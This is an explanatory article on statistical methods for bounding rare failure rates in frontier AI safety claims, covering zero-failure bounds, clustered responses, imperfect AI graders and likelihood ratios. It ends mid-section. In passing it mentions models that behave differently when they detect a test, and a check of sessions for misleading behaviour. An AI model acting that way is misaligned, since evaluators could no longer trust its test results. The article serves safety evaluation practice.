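# Statistical tools for stating confidence and residual risk in frontier AI safety claims

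## What a safety claim about rare failures says

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Today these are mostly very large neural networks that write text and computer code and, increasingly, operate other software. The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit (2024) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Lawmakers use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy because it is easier to check. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to a large machine-learning conference, adopts two legal thresholds: 10^25 operations from the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 from a Californian law, SB-53. It also counts a model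 below these thresholds as frontier if there is evidence of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks on its own.

Developers test such models before release and publish conclusions about their safety. Twelve leading companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues, and each framework contains such claims. Statistics is needed because many of the claims concern failures that almost never happen. A test of ten thousand responses is enough to measure a failure that occurs in one response out of ten, but a failure that occurs in one out of a million will almost certainly not appear in it. That rarer failure may still happen every day in a service with millions of users.

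### Four kinds of claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. "We take safety seriously" does not qualify. Claims fall roughly into four kinds, which differ in what would show them false.

A rate claim sets an upper limit on how often something goes wrong, for example that the model gives harmful instructions in fewer than one response in a thousand. The failure rate is the probability that one trial (a response, a conversation or a task) produces the harmful event. Too many failures refute a rate claim, but a single failure does not.

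A capability claim is a claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing at all, or cannot do it well enough to matter. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the example of an outside team that attacked a model and found that it gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons above a set threshold. One genuine success refutes such a claim, but a thousand failed attempts may only mean that nobody asked in the right way. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, therefore separates how often a model produces harm from whether any method could make it do so.

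A safeguard claim is about a protection the developer has built into the model or put around it, such as refusal training, a filter, or a monitor that scores inputs and outputs and raises an alarm. An example is "The model refuses 99% of jailbreak variants", where a jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the model's refusals. This claim holds for the attacks that testers thought to try, and an attacker who reads it will look for others.

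A residual-risk claim is the assertion that the danger remaining after safeguards is acceptable. It is usually the main claim of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Testing alone cannot settle this claim, because someone has to decide what risk is unacceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustrative threshold, under which risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths.

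Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, such as the share of harmful prompts a model refuses on a public benchmark, from normative claims, such as that the model is safe enough to release. Moving from the first kind to the second is common and easy to miss, and a developer can do it in a single sentence without adding evidence. For example, "the model refused 94% of harmful prompts, so the risk is low" doesn't explain how the refusal rate relates to the risk.

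### The parts of a complete claim

A developer who makes a claim about rare failures has to state seven things: the event, the trial unit, the population of uses, the exposure, the bound, the confidence level and the assumptions. If any of these is missing, careful readers can interpret the claim differently.

The event is whatever counts as a failure, and the failure rate depends on how it is defined. A strict grader that flags borderline answers will report a higher rate than a lenient one on the same answers, so Kaur argues that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compared several models under narrower and broader definitions of failure, some of which counted any non-refusal or gibberish, and the ratios between the models' failure rates changed with the definition. *Automated Evaluation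 of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It tells evaluators to fix the definition in advance, because the definition limits what they can later claim. Where software does the grading, the guide also asks them to check it against human judgement on a representative sample.

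The trial unit is the thing being counted, and mistakes about it are probably the easiest to make. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested each prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in 20 configurations. A single response agreed with the majority verdict of the 20 only 92.5% of the time, so a test with one response per prompt would have misclassified about 7.5% of the prompts. Reducing the randomness does not remove the problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) still recorded failures in about 5.5% of cases at temperature zero, the least random setting.

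Kaur uses an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a plain refusal on four of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there were between 4 and 20 bad responses, and the failure rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%. The rate per response matters more to users, since responses are what they receive, but it cannot be calculated exactly from the card. Confusing the units is a worse error when an expert sends a model a hundred probes and shapes each one in light of the last answer, because the whole campaign is one trial.

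The population of uses is the set of situations that the claim covers. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. A claim about the wider set has to allow for chance in which questions were included in the benchmark, and NIST calculates its uncertainty differently. Even the wider set may not match the requests that users make. For example, a model that fails only on requests in Portuguese would pass an English test of any length.

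Exposure is the number of uses over which a deployed system can fail. The expected number of failures is simply

expected failures = number of uses × failure rate

which *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* applies to whole deployments. Take a failure rate of one in a million. An internal tool with a thousand uses a day would fail about once in three years. A public service with a hundred million uses a day would fail about a hundred times a day. The failure rate is the same and the two systems are in quite different trouble. Exposure is also what links a rate per response to a limit per year like the one Buhl and colleagues sketch, though a further estimate is needed there: how often a harmful response leads to a catastrophe.

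The bound is the highest failure rate the developer is prepared to defend, such as one failure in a thousand responses. A test with no recorded failures is only an observation, and calculating a bound from it requires a confidence level. A bound means very little without its confidence level, because from the same data a developer can state a lower bound with less confidence or a higher bound with more.

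The last part of a safety claim is its assumptions. Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend that researchers state which version of the system they tested, in what environment, with which components (filters, monitors, human reviewers), and which uncertainties remain, such as grader error or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Buhl and colleagues add a time limit on the claim and a list of changes that would require a new assessment. Current practice falls far short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that showed how much related trials depended on one another.

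### Why 95% confidence is not a 95% chance of safety

Three different quantities can appear as percentages in a safety claim. The failure rate is a property of the model in use, the confidence level is a property of the procedure that produced the bound, and the probability that the system is safe is a person's degree of belief, given everything that person knows.

An upper confidence bound is computed by a procedure that gives a value below the true failure rate in at most a stated share of repetitions, 5% for a 95% bound. This guarantee applies to the procedure over many imagined repetitions of the test, not to the single bound a developer has computed, which is either above the true rate or below it. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the term "fundamental confidence fallacy" for the mistake of treating the stated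 percentage as the probability that a particular computed interval contains the true value. They quote Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who worked out the theory, denying that the percentage can be read this way.

Their simplest example is a deliberately silly procedure for estimating a population's unknown average from two independent draws. If the first number is larger, the interval runs from minus infinity to infinity; otherwise, it is empty. The interval contains the average half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure. But nobody who has seen the result would be 50% sure that the interval contains the average, since the infinite interval must contain it and the empty one cannot.

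Even for a useful test, the confidence level can differ widely from the probability that a model it passes is safe. Imagine 100 models, and call a model unsafe if its failure rate is above the level its developer claims. Suppose a test passes every safe model and wrongly passes 5% of unsafe ones, an error known as false certification. If 80 of the models are unsafe, about 4 of them pass along with the 20 safe ones, so about one certified model in six is unsafe. If only 20 are unsafe, about 1 passes along with the 80 safe ones, so the share is about one in 81. The share depends on how common unsafe models were before testing, which the confidence level doesn't measure.

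Turning a test result into a probability of safety therefore requires a prior, a statement of how probable different failure rates were before the test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* makes the same point about intervals in general, and adds that even their 95% long-run coverage holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. People can reasonably disagree about priors. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) models three assessors who start with different beliefs about whether a piece of software meets its reliability target. All three see the same failure-free tests, and those who began more confident are still more confident once testing is under way.

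A review of empirical studies, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found the misreading in every population researchers had investigated, including experienced, well-educated people.

Safety cases add to the confusion by using "confidence" in a second sense. Barrett and colleagues, following earlier work on safety engineering, use it for the degree of belief that an argument supports its main claim. They compare it to weather forecasting. If a forecaster's predictions of sun have been wrong one time in 20, and the record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can claim 95% confidence in tomorrow's forecast. The 95% attached to a statistical bound instead describes the error rate of a method, so a document that reports "95% confidence" without saying which sense it means omits important information.

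### From the test to the world

Even a correctly stated bound strictly applies only to the conditions of the test. Kaur sets out three conditions for extending it to real use. Statistical sufficiency means there are enough trials to distinguish a real difference in safety from luck. Distributional validity means the test inputs represent those the model will receive after release. Structural generalisation means good behaviour extends beyond the tested wording, so that the model passes because it avoids the harm and not because it recognises familiar phrases. Collecting more responses to the same prompts can help only with statistical sufficiency, which is also the easiest condition to meet by spending more on testing.

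### An invented example

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for convenience. A developer is about to release a language model to the public. Its testers write 500 prompts asking for help in breaking into computer systems, and the model answers each prompt 20 times. An automated grader reads all 10,000 responses and records no failures. A separate check has shown that the grader catches 80% of real failures. After release, the developer expects 10 million uses a day, each consisting of one request and one response.

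The developer would like to announce that its model "almost never" gives such help. Set against the parts of a complete claim, the material so far looks like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developer has |
|---|---|
| Event | A response that gives usable help in breaking into a computer system |
| Trial unit | One response |
| Population of uses | Requests from the public; the testers wrote the prompts themselves and did not draw them from real traffic |
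| Exposure | 10 million responses a day |
| Bound | None yet |
| Confidence level | 95%, by the developer's choice |
| Assumptions | None written down yet |

The empty rows are one difficulty. Another is that the grader misses one real failure in five, so failures may have occurred even though none were recorded. It is also unclear how much evidence the 10,000 responses provide, because 20 answers to one prompt are likely to resemble each other more than answers to 20 different prompts would.

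## Confidence bounds from tests with few or no failures

The developer in the invented example has recorded no failures in 10,000 responses but has not yet calculated a bound on the failure rate. A model that never fails would always produce this result, but one that fails on average once in 20,000 responses would also produce it about three times in five. When a test records no failures, the upper confidence bound is the failure rate above which that result would be unlikely.

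### A clean test

If every response fails independently with the same probability p, and the grader never makes a mistake, then a test of n responses shows no failures with probability (1 − p)^n. In a test of 10,000 responses, a model with a failure rate of 0.01% shows no failures 37% of the time. At 0.03% this happens 5% of the time, and at 0.1% about once in 22,000 tests.

The developer has to decide how small this probability must be before ruling a failure rate out. The usual symbol for the limit is α (alpha), and an α of 5% corresponds to 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to α and solving for p gives

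upper confidence bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 10,000 responses with no failures and α = 0.05, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.02995%, or about one failure in 3,300 responses. If the true rate is higher than that, fewer than 5% of repeated tests would have no failures, so the bound would be too low less than 5% of the time.

The bound can be estimated without a calculator. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the equation becomes approximately np = ln(1/α). For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996, so the bound is very nearly 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The estimate is slightly too high. After 100 trials without a failure, it is 3% and the exact bound is 2.95%; after ten, it is 30% and the exact bound is 26%.

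*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* reports zero failures for one routine event: its language-model grader returned a usable label in all 72,620 attempts. The rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.004% on the rate at which the grader fails to return a usable label.

The numerator changes with the confidence level. It is 4.6 for 99% confidence and 6.9 for 99.9%, so a developer who wants to go from 95% to 99.9% needs only 2.3 times as many clean trials. A bound ten times lower needs ten times as many. Turned round, the formula gives the size of test needed for a claim:

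n = ln α / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Claiming a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence requires 299 trials with no failures. Kaur points out that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for this. At the same confidence, claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 such trials, and claiming a rate below one in a million requires about three million.

### One failure, or two

A single failure doesn't make the data useless. The method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934 extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. The upper bound is the value of p at which a test would produce k or fewer failures with probability α. For one failure, the equation is

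(1 − p)^n + n p (1 − p)^(n−1) = α

where the first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. For large n and small p, the left side depends almost entirely on the expected number of failures, λ = np, and the equation simplifies to e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = α. With α = 0.05 the solution is λ = 4.74, so the bound is about 4.7/n. Two failures add a term λ²/2 inside the bracket and give about 6.3/n.

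| Failures in 10,000 responses | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% | 3.0/n |
| 1 | 0.010% | 0.047% | 4.7/n |
| 2 | 0.020% | 0.063% | 6.3/n |
| 4 | 0.040% | 0.092% | 9.2/n |
| 10 | 0.100% | 0.170% | 17.0/n |

With one failure the bound is nearly five times the observed rate, and with ten it is less than twice. A developer can therefore claim a rate below 0.05% after one failure in 10,000 responses, but not after two. A developer who expects one failure and still wants to claim 0.03% should plan for about 15,800 responses. The developer has to fix the number of responses before the test starts, because adding more after a failure invalidates the stated confidence level.

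Statistical software often prints a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, which allows 2.5% error at each end. Its upper limit after a clean test is about 3.7/n. The one-sided and two-sided versions are both valid, but a report should state which one it uses.

Statisticians call the method exact because its error rate never exceeds α, though it can be well below α. After 10,000 responses, the lowest possible bound is 0.03%. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, the bound will be above it in every repetition of the test, not just in 95% of them.

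### Why the textbook interval fails

Many introductory courses teach a different interval, based on the normal distribution:

observed rate ± 1.96 × √( observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / n )

If the observed failure rate is zero, the expression under the square root is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Taken literally, ten clean responses would prove that a model never fails. This happens because the formula estimates the spread of the results from the observed rate, and a clean test has no spread. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the data many times and measures the variation, fails in the same way, because resampling 10,000 clean responses only produces more clean responses.

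The normal formula also works poorly when there are very few failures. With one failure in 10,000 trials, its one-sided 95% upper limit is 0.026%, which is lower than the exact limit for zero failures. Suppose the true rate is 0.03%, so that the test produces three failures on average. The formula's limit falls below the true rate whenever the test produces zero failures or one. This happens about 20% of the time, four times the 5% error rate that "95% confidence" implies.

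The Wilson score interval, which *The Instability of Safety* uses for the share of prompts with changing verdicts, is a better approximation. After a test with no failures, its two-sided upper limit is about 3.8/n, close to the exact 3.7/n. But the exact bound is easy to compute, so there is little reason to approximate it.

### A bound that is too cautious

Hoeffding's inequality, published in 1963, errs in the opposite direction. It limits how far the average of independent measurements can stray from its true value, provided that each measurement lies between 0 and 1. The resulting upper bound is

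observed rate + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

For 10,000 responses with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, about 41 times the exact bound of 0.03%. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it has to hold for any measurement between 0 and 1, including fair coin flips, which vary as much as such measurements can and far more than rare failures do. It also shrinks only with the square root of the number of responses, so a developer would need nearly 17 million responses with no failures to get it down to 0.03%.

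In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using Hoeffding's inequality to certify AI systems. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variations that a system must withstand. The developer would then have to show that an upper bound on the failure rate does not exceed the limit. Their example is a car's emergency braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. Software adds random disturbances, such as glare or scratches on the lens, to each test image and estimates how likely a disturbance is to cause a misclassification. It then averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin from the inequality.

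Levy and Perl take their example limit, one in a billion, from aviation. They note that a developer can use the inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99% confidence. For this limit, it is about 2.3 billion billion samples, which would take 73,000 years at a million tests a second. By the exact formula, 4.6 billion tests without a failure would be enough, and they would take 77 minutes at the same speed.

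Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative" and acknowledge that developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. They use these bounds instead of Clopper-Pearson because Clopper-Pearson works on counts of failures, whereas their scheme averages a fraction for each image. But most of the conservatism is avoidable, because Hoeffding's paper also contains a sharper version of the inequality that works for fractions. When every fraction is zero, it gives 1 − α^(1/n), the exact bound for a test with no failures.

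The estimates for individual images are a harder problem, because the software assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. Levy and Perl report that this assumption often fails for language models when the disturbances are typing errors. In one comparison with an exhaustive count, the estimated robustness was 94.44% and the true figure was 94.61%. That error of 0.17 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is more than a million times the limit of one in a billion. Hoeffding's margin does not cover this error, because it accounts only for chance in the selection of images.

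### Twenty answers to the same prompt

The 0.03% bound assumes that the 10,000 responses are independent. But the developer wrote only 500 prompts, and a model that has refused a prompt once will probably refuse it again.

Researchers have recently begun to measure how strongly answers to the same prompt resemble each other. *The Instability of Safety* sent 876 harmful prompts to four fairly small models (7 to 12 billion parameters), 20 times each. A grader sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts got more than one verdict. When the researcher merged partial answers into one of the other categories, leaving only safe and unsafe, the average share fell to between 11.4% and 17.8%. So on average, at least four prompts in five got the same safe-or-unsafe verdict all 20 times. The share of unstable prompts, meaning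 those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a verdict, varied by topic. It was 89% among 112 prompts that seemed from their keywords to concern copyrighted material, and zero among 15 prompts about self-harm.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports figures that allow a rough check of whether failures on repeated runs of a prompt are independent. Four models answered each prompt three times at temperature zero, and 14.4% of the answers were failures. If failures had been independent, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures. If the three answers to a prompt had always agreed, 85.6% would have had none. The actual share was 81.7%, much closer to full agreement than to independence.

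The standard measure of this resemblance is the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if answers to the same prompt always agree. When failures are rare, ρ is approximately the probability that a prompt that has just produced a failure will produce another on the next attempt.

If each prompt gets m answers, the correlation inflates the variance of the observed failure rate by a factor called the design effect:

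design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the variance of the sum of m correlated answers divided by what that variance would be if the answers were independent. The sum of m independent answers has m times the variance of one answer, and correlation adds ρ times the variance of one answer for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different answers. The effective sample size is the number of responses divided by the design effect. In the running example, m is 20. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, and the 10,000 responses are equivalent to about 3,448 independent ones. Asking each prompt 100 times instead of 20 would raise the effective size only to about 4,590, and further repetition could not raise it above 5,000, which is the number of prompts (500) divided by ρ. Asking 10,000 different prompts once each would give an effective size of 10,000.

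The original bound is correct if the developer claims only that the model's average failure rate on these 500 prompts is below 0.03%. Each new answer is a fresh draw from the model, and differences between the prompts' failure rates only make a clean result less likely for a given average. The correction is needed if the claim covers the wider set of requests that the prompts represent, because the result then depends on which prompts the testers happened to include, and they drew only 500.

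#### A better model than the shortcut

Putting the effective sample size of 3,448 into the formula for a clean test gives an approximate bound of 0.087%. It is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the probability of seeing no failures, and two sets of prompts can have the same variance but different probabilities of a clean result. The method is more awkward when there are failures, because the developer has to scale down their number too and may end up with a fractional count, such as 3.4 failures in 3,448 trials.

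A beta-binomial model works with the probabilities directly. It gives each prompt its own failure rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The average failure rate is a/(a + b), and ρ is 1/(a + b + 1). The probability that m answers to one prompt are all clean is a product of m fractions:

b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)

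Raising this to the power of the number of prompts gives the probability of a test with no failures. The developer holds ρ fixed and finds the average failure rate at which that probability is 5%.

| Assumed ρ | Effective sample size | Bound from the shortcut | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |
| 0.1 | 3,448 | 0.087% | 0.055% |
| 0.5 | 952 | 0.31% | 0.17% |
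| 0.8 | 617 | 0.48% | 0.33% |
| 1 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |

In this example the shortcut is too cautious, which is safer than being too lenient. The choice of ρ matters more than the choice of method, and a test with no failures can't show whether failures cluster. The developer therefore has to estimate ρ from another source, such as a similar model that did fail. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports figures that correspond to a ρ of about 0.8 under a beta-binomial model. Part of that comes from pooling four models with different failure rates, and temperature zero makes repeated answers more alike, but a ρ of 0.1 may well be optimistic.

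A developer can avoid guessing ρ by counting each prompt as a single trial that fails if any of its 20 answers fails. If none of 500 prompts fails, the upper bound on the share of failing prompts is 0.60%. The failure rate per response cannot be higher than that share, so 0.60% is a valid bound on it too, whatever ρ is. The prompts must still be independent of each other, so fifty rewordings of one idea for a cyberattack do not count as fifty prompts.

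#### What the Claude 2 figures allow

Clustering also matters for the 2023 Claude 2 model card, where four of 328 prompts failed but the number of bad responses could be anywhere from four to 20.

If there were only four bad responses, each to a different prompt, there is no sign of clustering, and the exact bound for four failures in 1,640 trials is 0.56%. If all five responses to each of the four prompts were bad, responses to the same prompt always agreed, so five responses contain no more information than one. The evidence is then four failures in 328 trials, and the bound is 2.8%. The same published result therefore supports two bounds that differ by a factor of five. Reporting the number of bad responses on the card would have removed most of the ambiguity.

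### Graders that make mistakes

Developers increasingly use another AI model to review large numbers of responses instead of reading them by hand. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a test in which another model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. If such a review found no cases of one kind, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 0.07% on its rate, but this bound would hold only if the reviewer missed no cases.

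Graders miss some failures, and they disagree with each other. In *The Instability of Safety*, two AI graders labeled the same 35,005 responses. Llama 3.1 70B labeled 1,955 as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled 2,915, but only 1,417 got that label from both. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also inconsistent when one tested model gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts. For nine of those prompts, it did not give all five answers the same label.

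Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it lets pass. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how they determine the rate that a grader reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first part consists of real failures that the grader caught, and the second of false positives. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

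true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction works only if the grader is more likely to flag a failure than a harmless response, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. When the grader is barely better than chance, the correction's denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the inputs become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the confidence interval can then widen sharply.

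#### How false positives hide rare failures

When failures are rare, even a good grader can flag far more harmless responses than real failures. If a model has a true failure rate of 0.01% and the grader has 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 10,000 responses will contain one real failure on average, but the grader will flag about 100 harmless responses. The observed failure rate will be about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. If the true rate were ten times higher, the expected number of flags would rise only from 101 to 108, and chance alone moves the count by about ten in either direction.

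In principle the correction subtracts the false positives, but for such a rare failure the developer has to know the specificity extremely precisely. Estimating a 1% false-positive rate to within about 0.01 percentage points takes nearly a million harmless responses with reliable labels. Published calibrations are much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, and checked it on 164 pairs with known answers. Its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity 91 out of 94. To account for uncertainty, the study resampled whole papers, because comments on one paper are related, and varied the sensitivity and specificity at the same time. This is good practice for similar comments, which are common. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 8%, so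 the same calibration would be almost useless for estimating the rate of an event that happens once in a thousand cases.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* checked its grader's labels by manually reviewing 100 randomly chosen outputs. Even if every label had been right, the rule of three would allow a grader error rate of up to 3%, which is higher than the 1.3% rate at which one of the tested models gave harmful answers.

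Two of the recent papers describe ways to get more from a limited number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes allocating the labelling effort adaptively, which shortens the confidence interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, which takes the failure rate in a human-labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the rate the grader reports on the whole test and the rate it reports on the sample. Both approaches suit failures that are common enough to appear among the human labels. If neither the human labels nor the grader's contain a failure, PPI++ estimates a failure rate of zero, which is the case where the normal approximation breaks down.

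When failures are rare, a simpler remedy is to have people read every response the grader flags. In the example, that is about 100 responses instead of 10,000. If the readers are reliable, this removes the false positives, and the only remaining errors are the failures the grader missed.

#### When the grader reports nothing

When an AI grader reports no failures, there are no flagged cases to review, and the problem is the failures it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI graders for agents that carry out transactions with customers over several turns of conversation. The graders recognised only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure, and for one batch of conversations the reported failure rate was 0%. The Rogan-Gladen correction cannot help in that case, because zero divided by the grader's sensitivity is still zero, however low the sensitivity. The paper concludes that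 a 0% rate from an AI grader cannot be used to bound the true rate without independent human data.

That conclusion is right, and the human data it calls for are those that measure sensitivity. Once the developer has a figure for sensitivity, a bound is available even though the corrected estimate is stuck at zero. False positives can only add to the observed rate, so sensitivity multiplied by the true rate is never more than the observed rate. It follows that

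bound on the true rate = bound on the observed rate / sensitivity

A sensitivity of 80% raises the bound by a quarter, and a sensitivity of 20% multiplies it by five.

A grader's sensitivity is difficult to measure on the models that look safest, because they produce few or no failures. Developers usually have to use failures from another model or write their own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes the grader performs equally well on each. A grader that catches 80% of crude break-in instructions may catch far fewer of the subtle ones that a more capable model would produce.

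### The running example

The developer can now calculate a bound. Taken at face value, 10,000 clean responses give 0.03%. The developer assumes a ρ of 0.1, which reduces the effective sample size to 3,448 and raises the bound to 0.087%. Dividing by the grader's sensitivity of 80% gives

0.087% / 0.8 ≈ 0.11%

or about one failure in 920 responses. The bound is now almost four times as high as it was, and the data have not changed.

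The 0.11% is a first-order approximation that uses the shortcut for related responses and treats both ρ and the sensitivity as known. With the beta-binomial model in place of the shortcut, the same division gives about 0.07%. With a ρ of 0.8, the shortcut gives 0.6%. Counting each prompt as one trial, which needs no value of ρ, gives 0.75%. Uncertainty about the grader has a smaller effect here. If the 80% sensitivity came from a check in which the grader caught 80 of 100 known failures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the bound to 0.12%. That calculation adds a second 5% chance of error, so the combined confidence is only 90%.

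The developer can therefore write 0.11% in the empty row for the bound, as long as the assumptions row lists what the figure depends on: a ρ of 0.1, a sensitivity of 80% for every kind of failure that matters, and 500 prompts that can be treated as a random sample of the public's requests. No calculation supports the last assumption, because the testers wrote the prompts themselves.

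## How far a clean test should change belief

The developer can defend the 0.11% bound, but a reader who doubted the model before the test also wants to know how much less to doubt it now. That depends on how differently a safe and an unsafe model would have performed on the same test.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another. Here the hypotheses are two failure rates, a worrying one, p₁, and a lower, acceptable one, p₀. The chance of a clean test of n independent trials is again (1 − p)^n, so

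likelihood ratio = (1 − p₁)^n / (1 − p₀)^n ≈ e^(−n(p₁ − p₀))

The new odds on the worrying rate are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth.

Kaur compares failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% for a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. She chose a factor of two because safety reports claim a halving more often than any other improvement. A clean test is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so a reader who thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of 44% instead of 50%.

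The exponent in the approximation is the difference between the two models' expected numbers of failures, here 0.52 and 0.26. If failures become rarer and the test stays the same size, both numbers shrink towards zero and the ratio approaches 1. Either model would then almost certainly pass, so passing is hardly evidence for one over the other.

| Worrying rate (acceptable rate is half) | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | Ratio after one failure in 520 |
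|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

Cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 clean prompts at a worrying rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and about 460,000 at 0.001%.

A clean test would still be limited evidence if the acceptable rate were further below 0.1% than 0.05% is. Even when the alternative is a model that never fails, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of (1 − 0.001)^520, or 0.59, which is the lowest any choice of acceptable rate can produce.

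### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. Evidence of safety and evidence of danger have separate ceilings. On a passive benchmark, where the list of prompts is fixed in advance, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence of safety, so the safety ceiling is the factor by which a clean result shifts the odds. Relabelling or re-aggregating the scores afterwards cannot raise this ceiling. A stricter grader can raise it by increasing the failure rate, but the developer's claim then covers a broader event.

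Turning the formula round gives the failure rate below which a clean benchmark cannot shift the odds by a required amount:

boundary ≈ ln(1/τ) / (N × (1 − r))

where N is the largest number of independent trials the developer can afford, r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the worrying one, and τ is the likelihood ratio required. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and the modest aim of halving the odds, the boundary is 0.0014%, or about one failure in 72,000 trials. For anything rarer, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

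The formula is sound, but the figure of 100,000 trials is Kaur's assumption about testing budgets. A developer who could run and grade 100 million automated trials would lower the boundary by a factor of a thousand. Kaur also leaves open whether adaptive testing, where each prompt depends on earlier answers, could do better than the formula allows. She does not claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary, since nobody has measured most of the true rates.

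#### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Kaur also calculates a crossing rate, at which a clean test and a single failure would shift the odds by equal factors in opposite directions:

crossing rate ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n × (1 − r))

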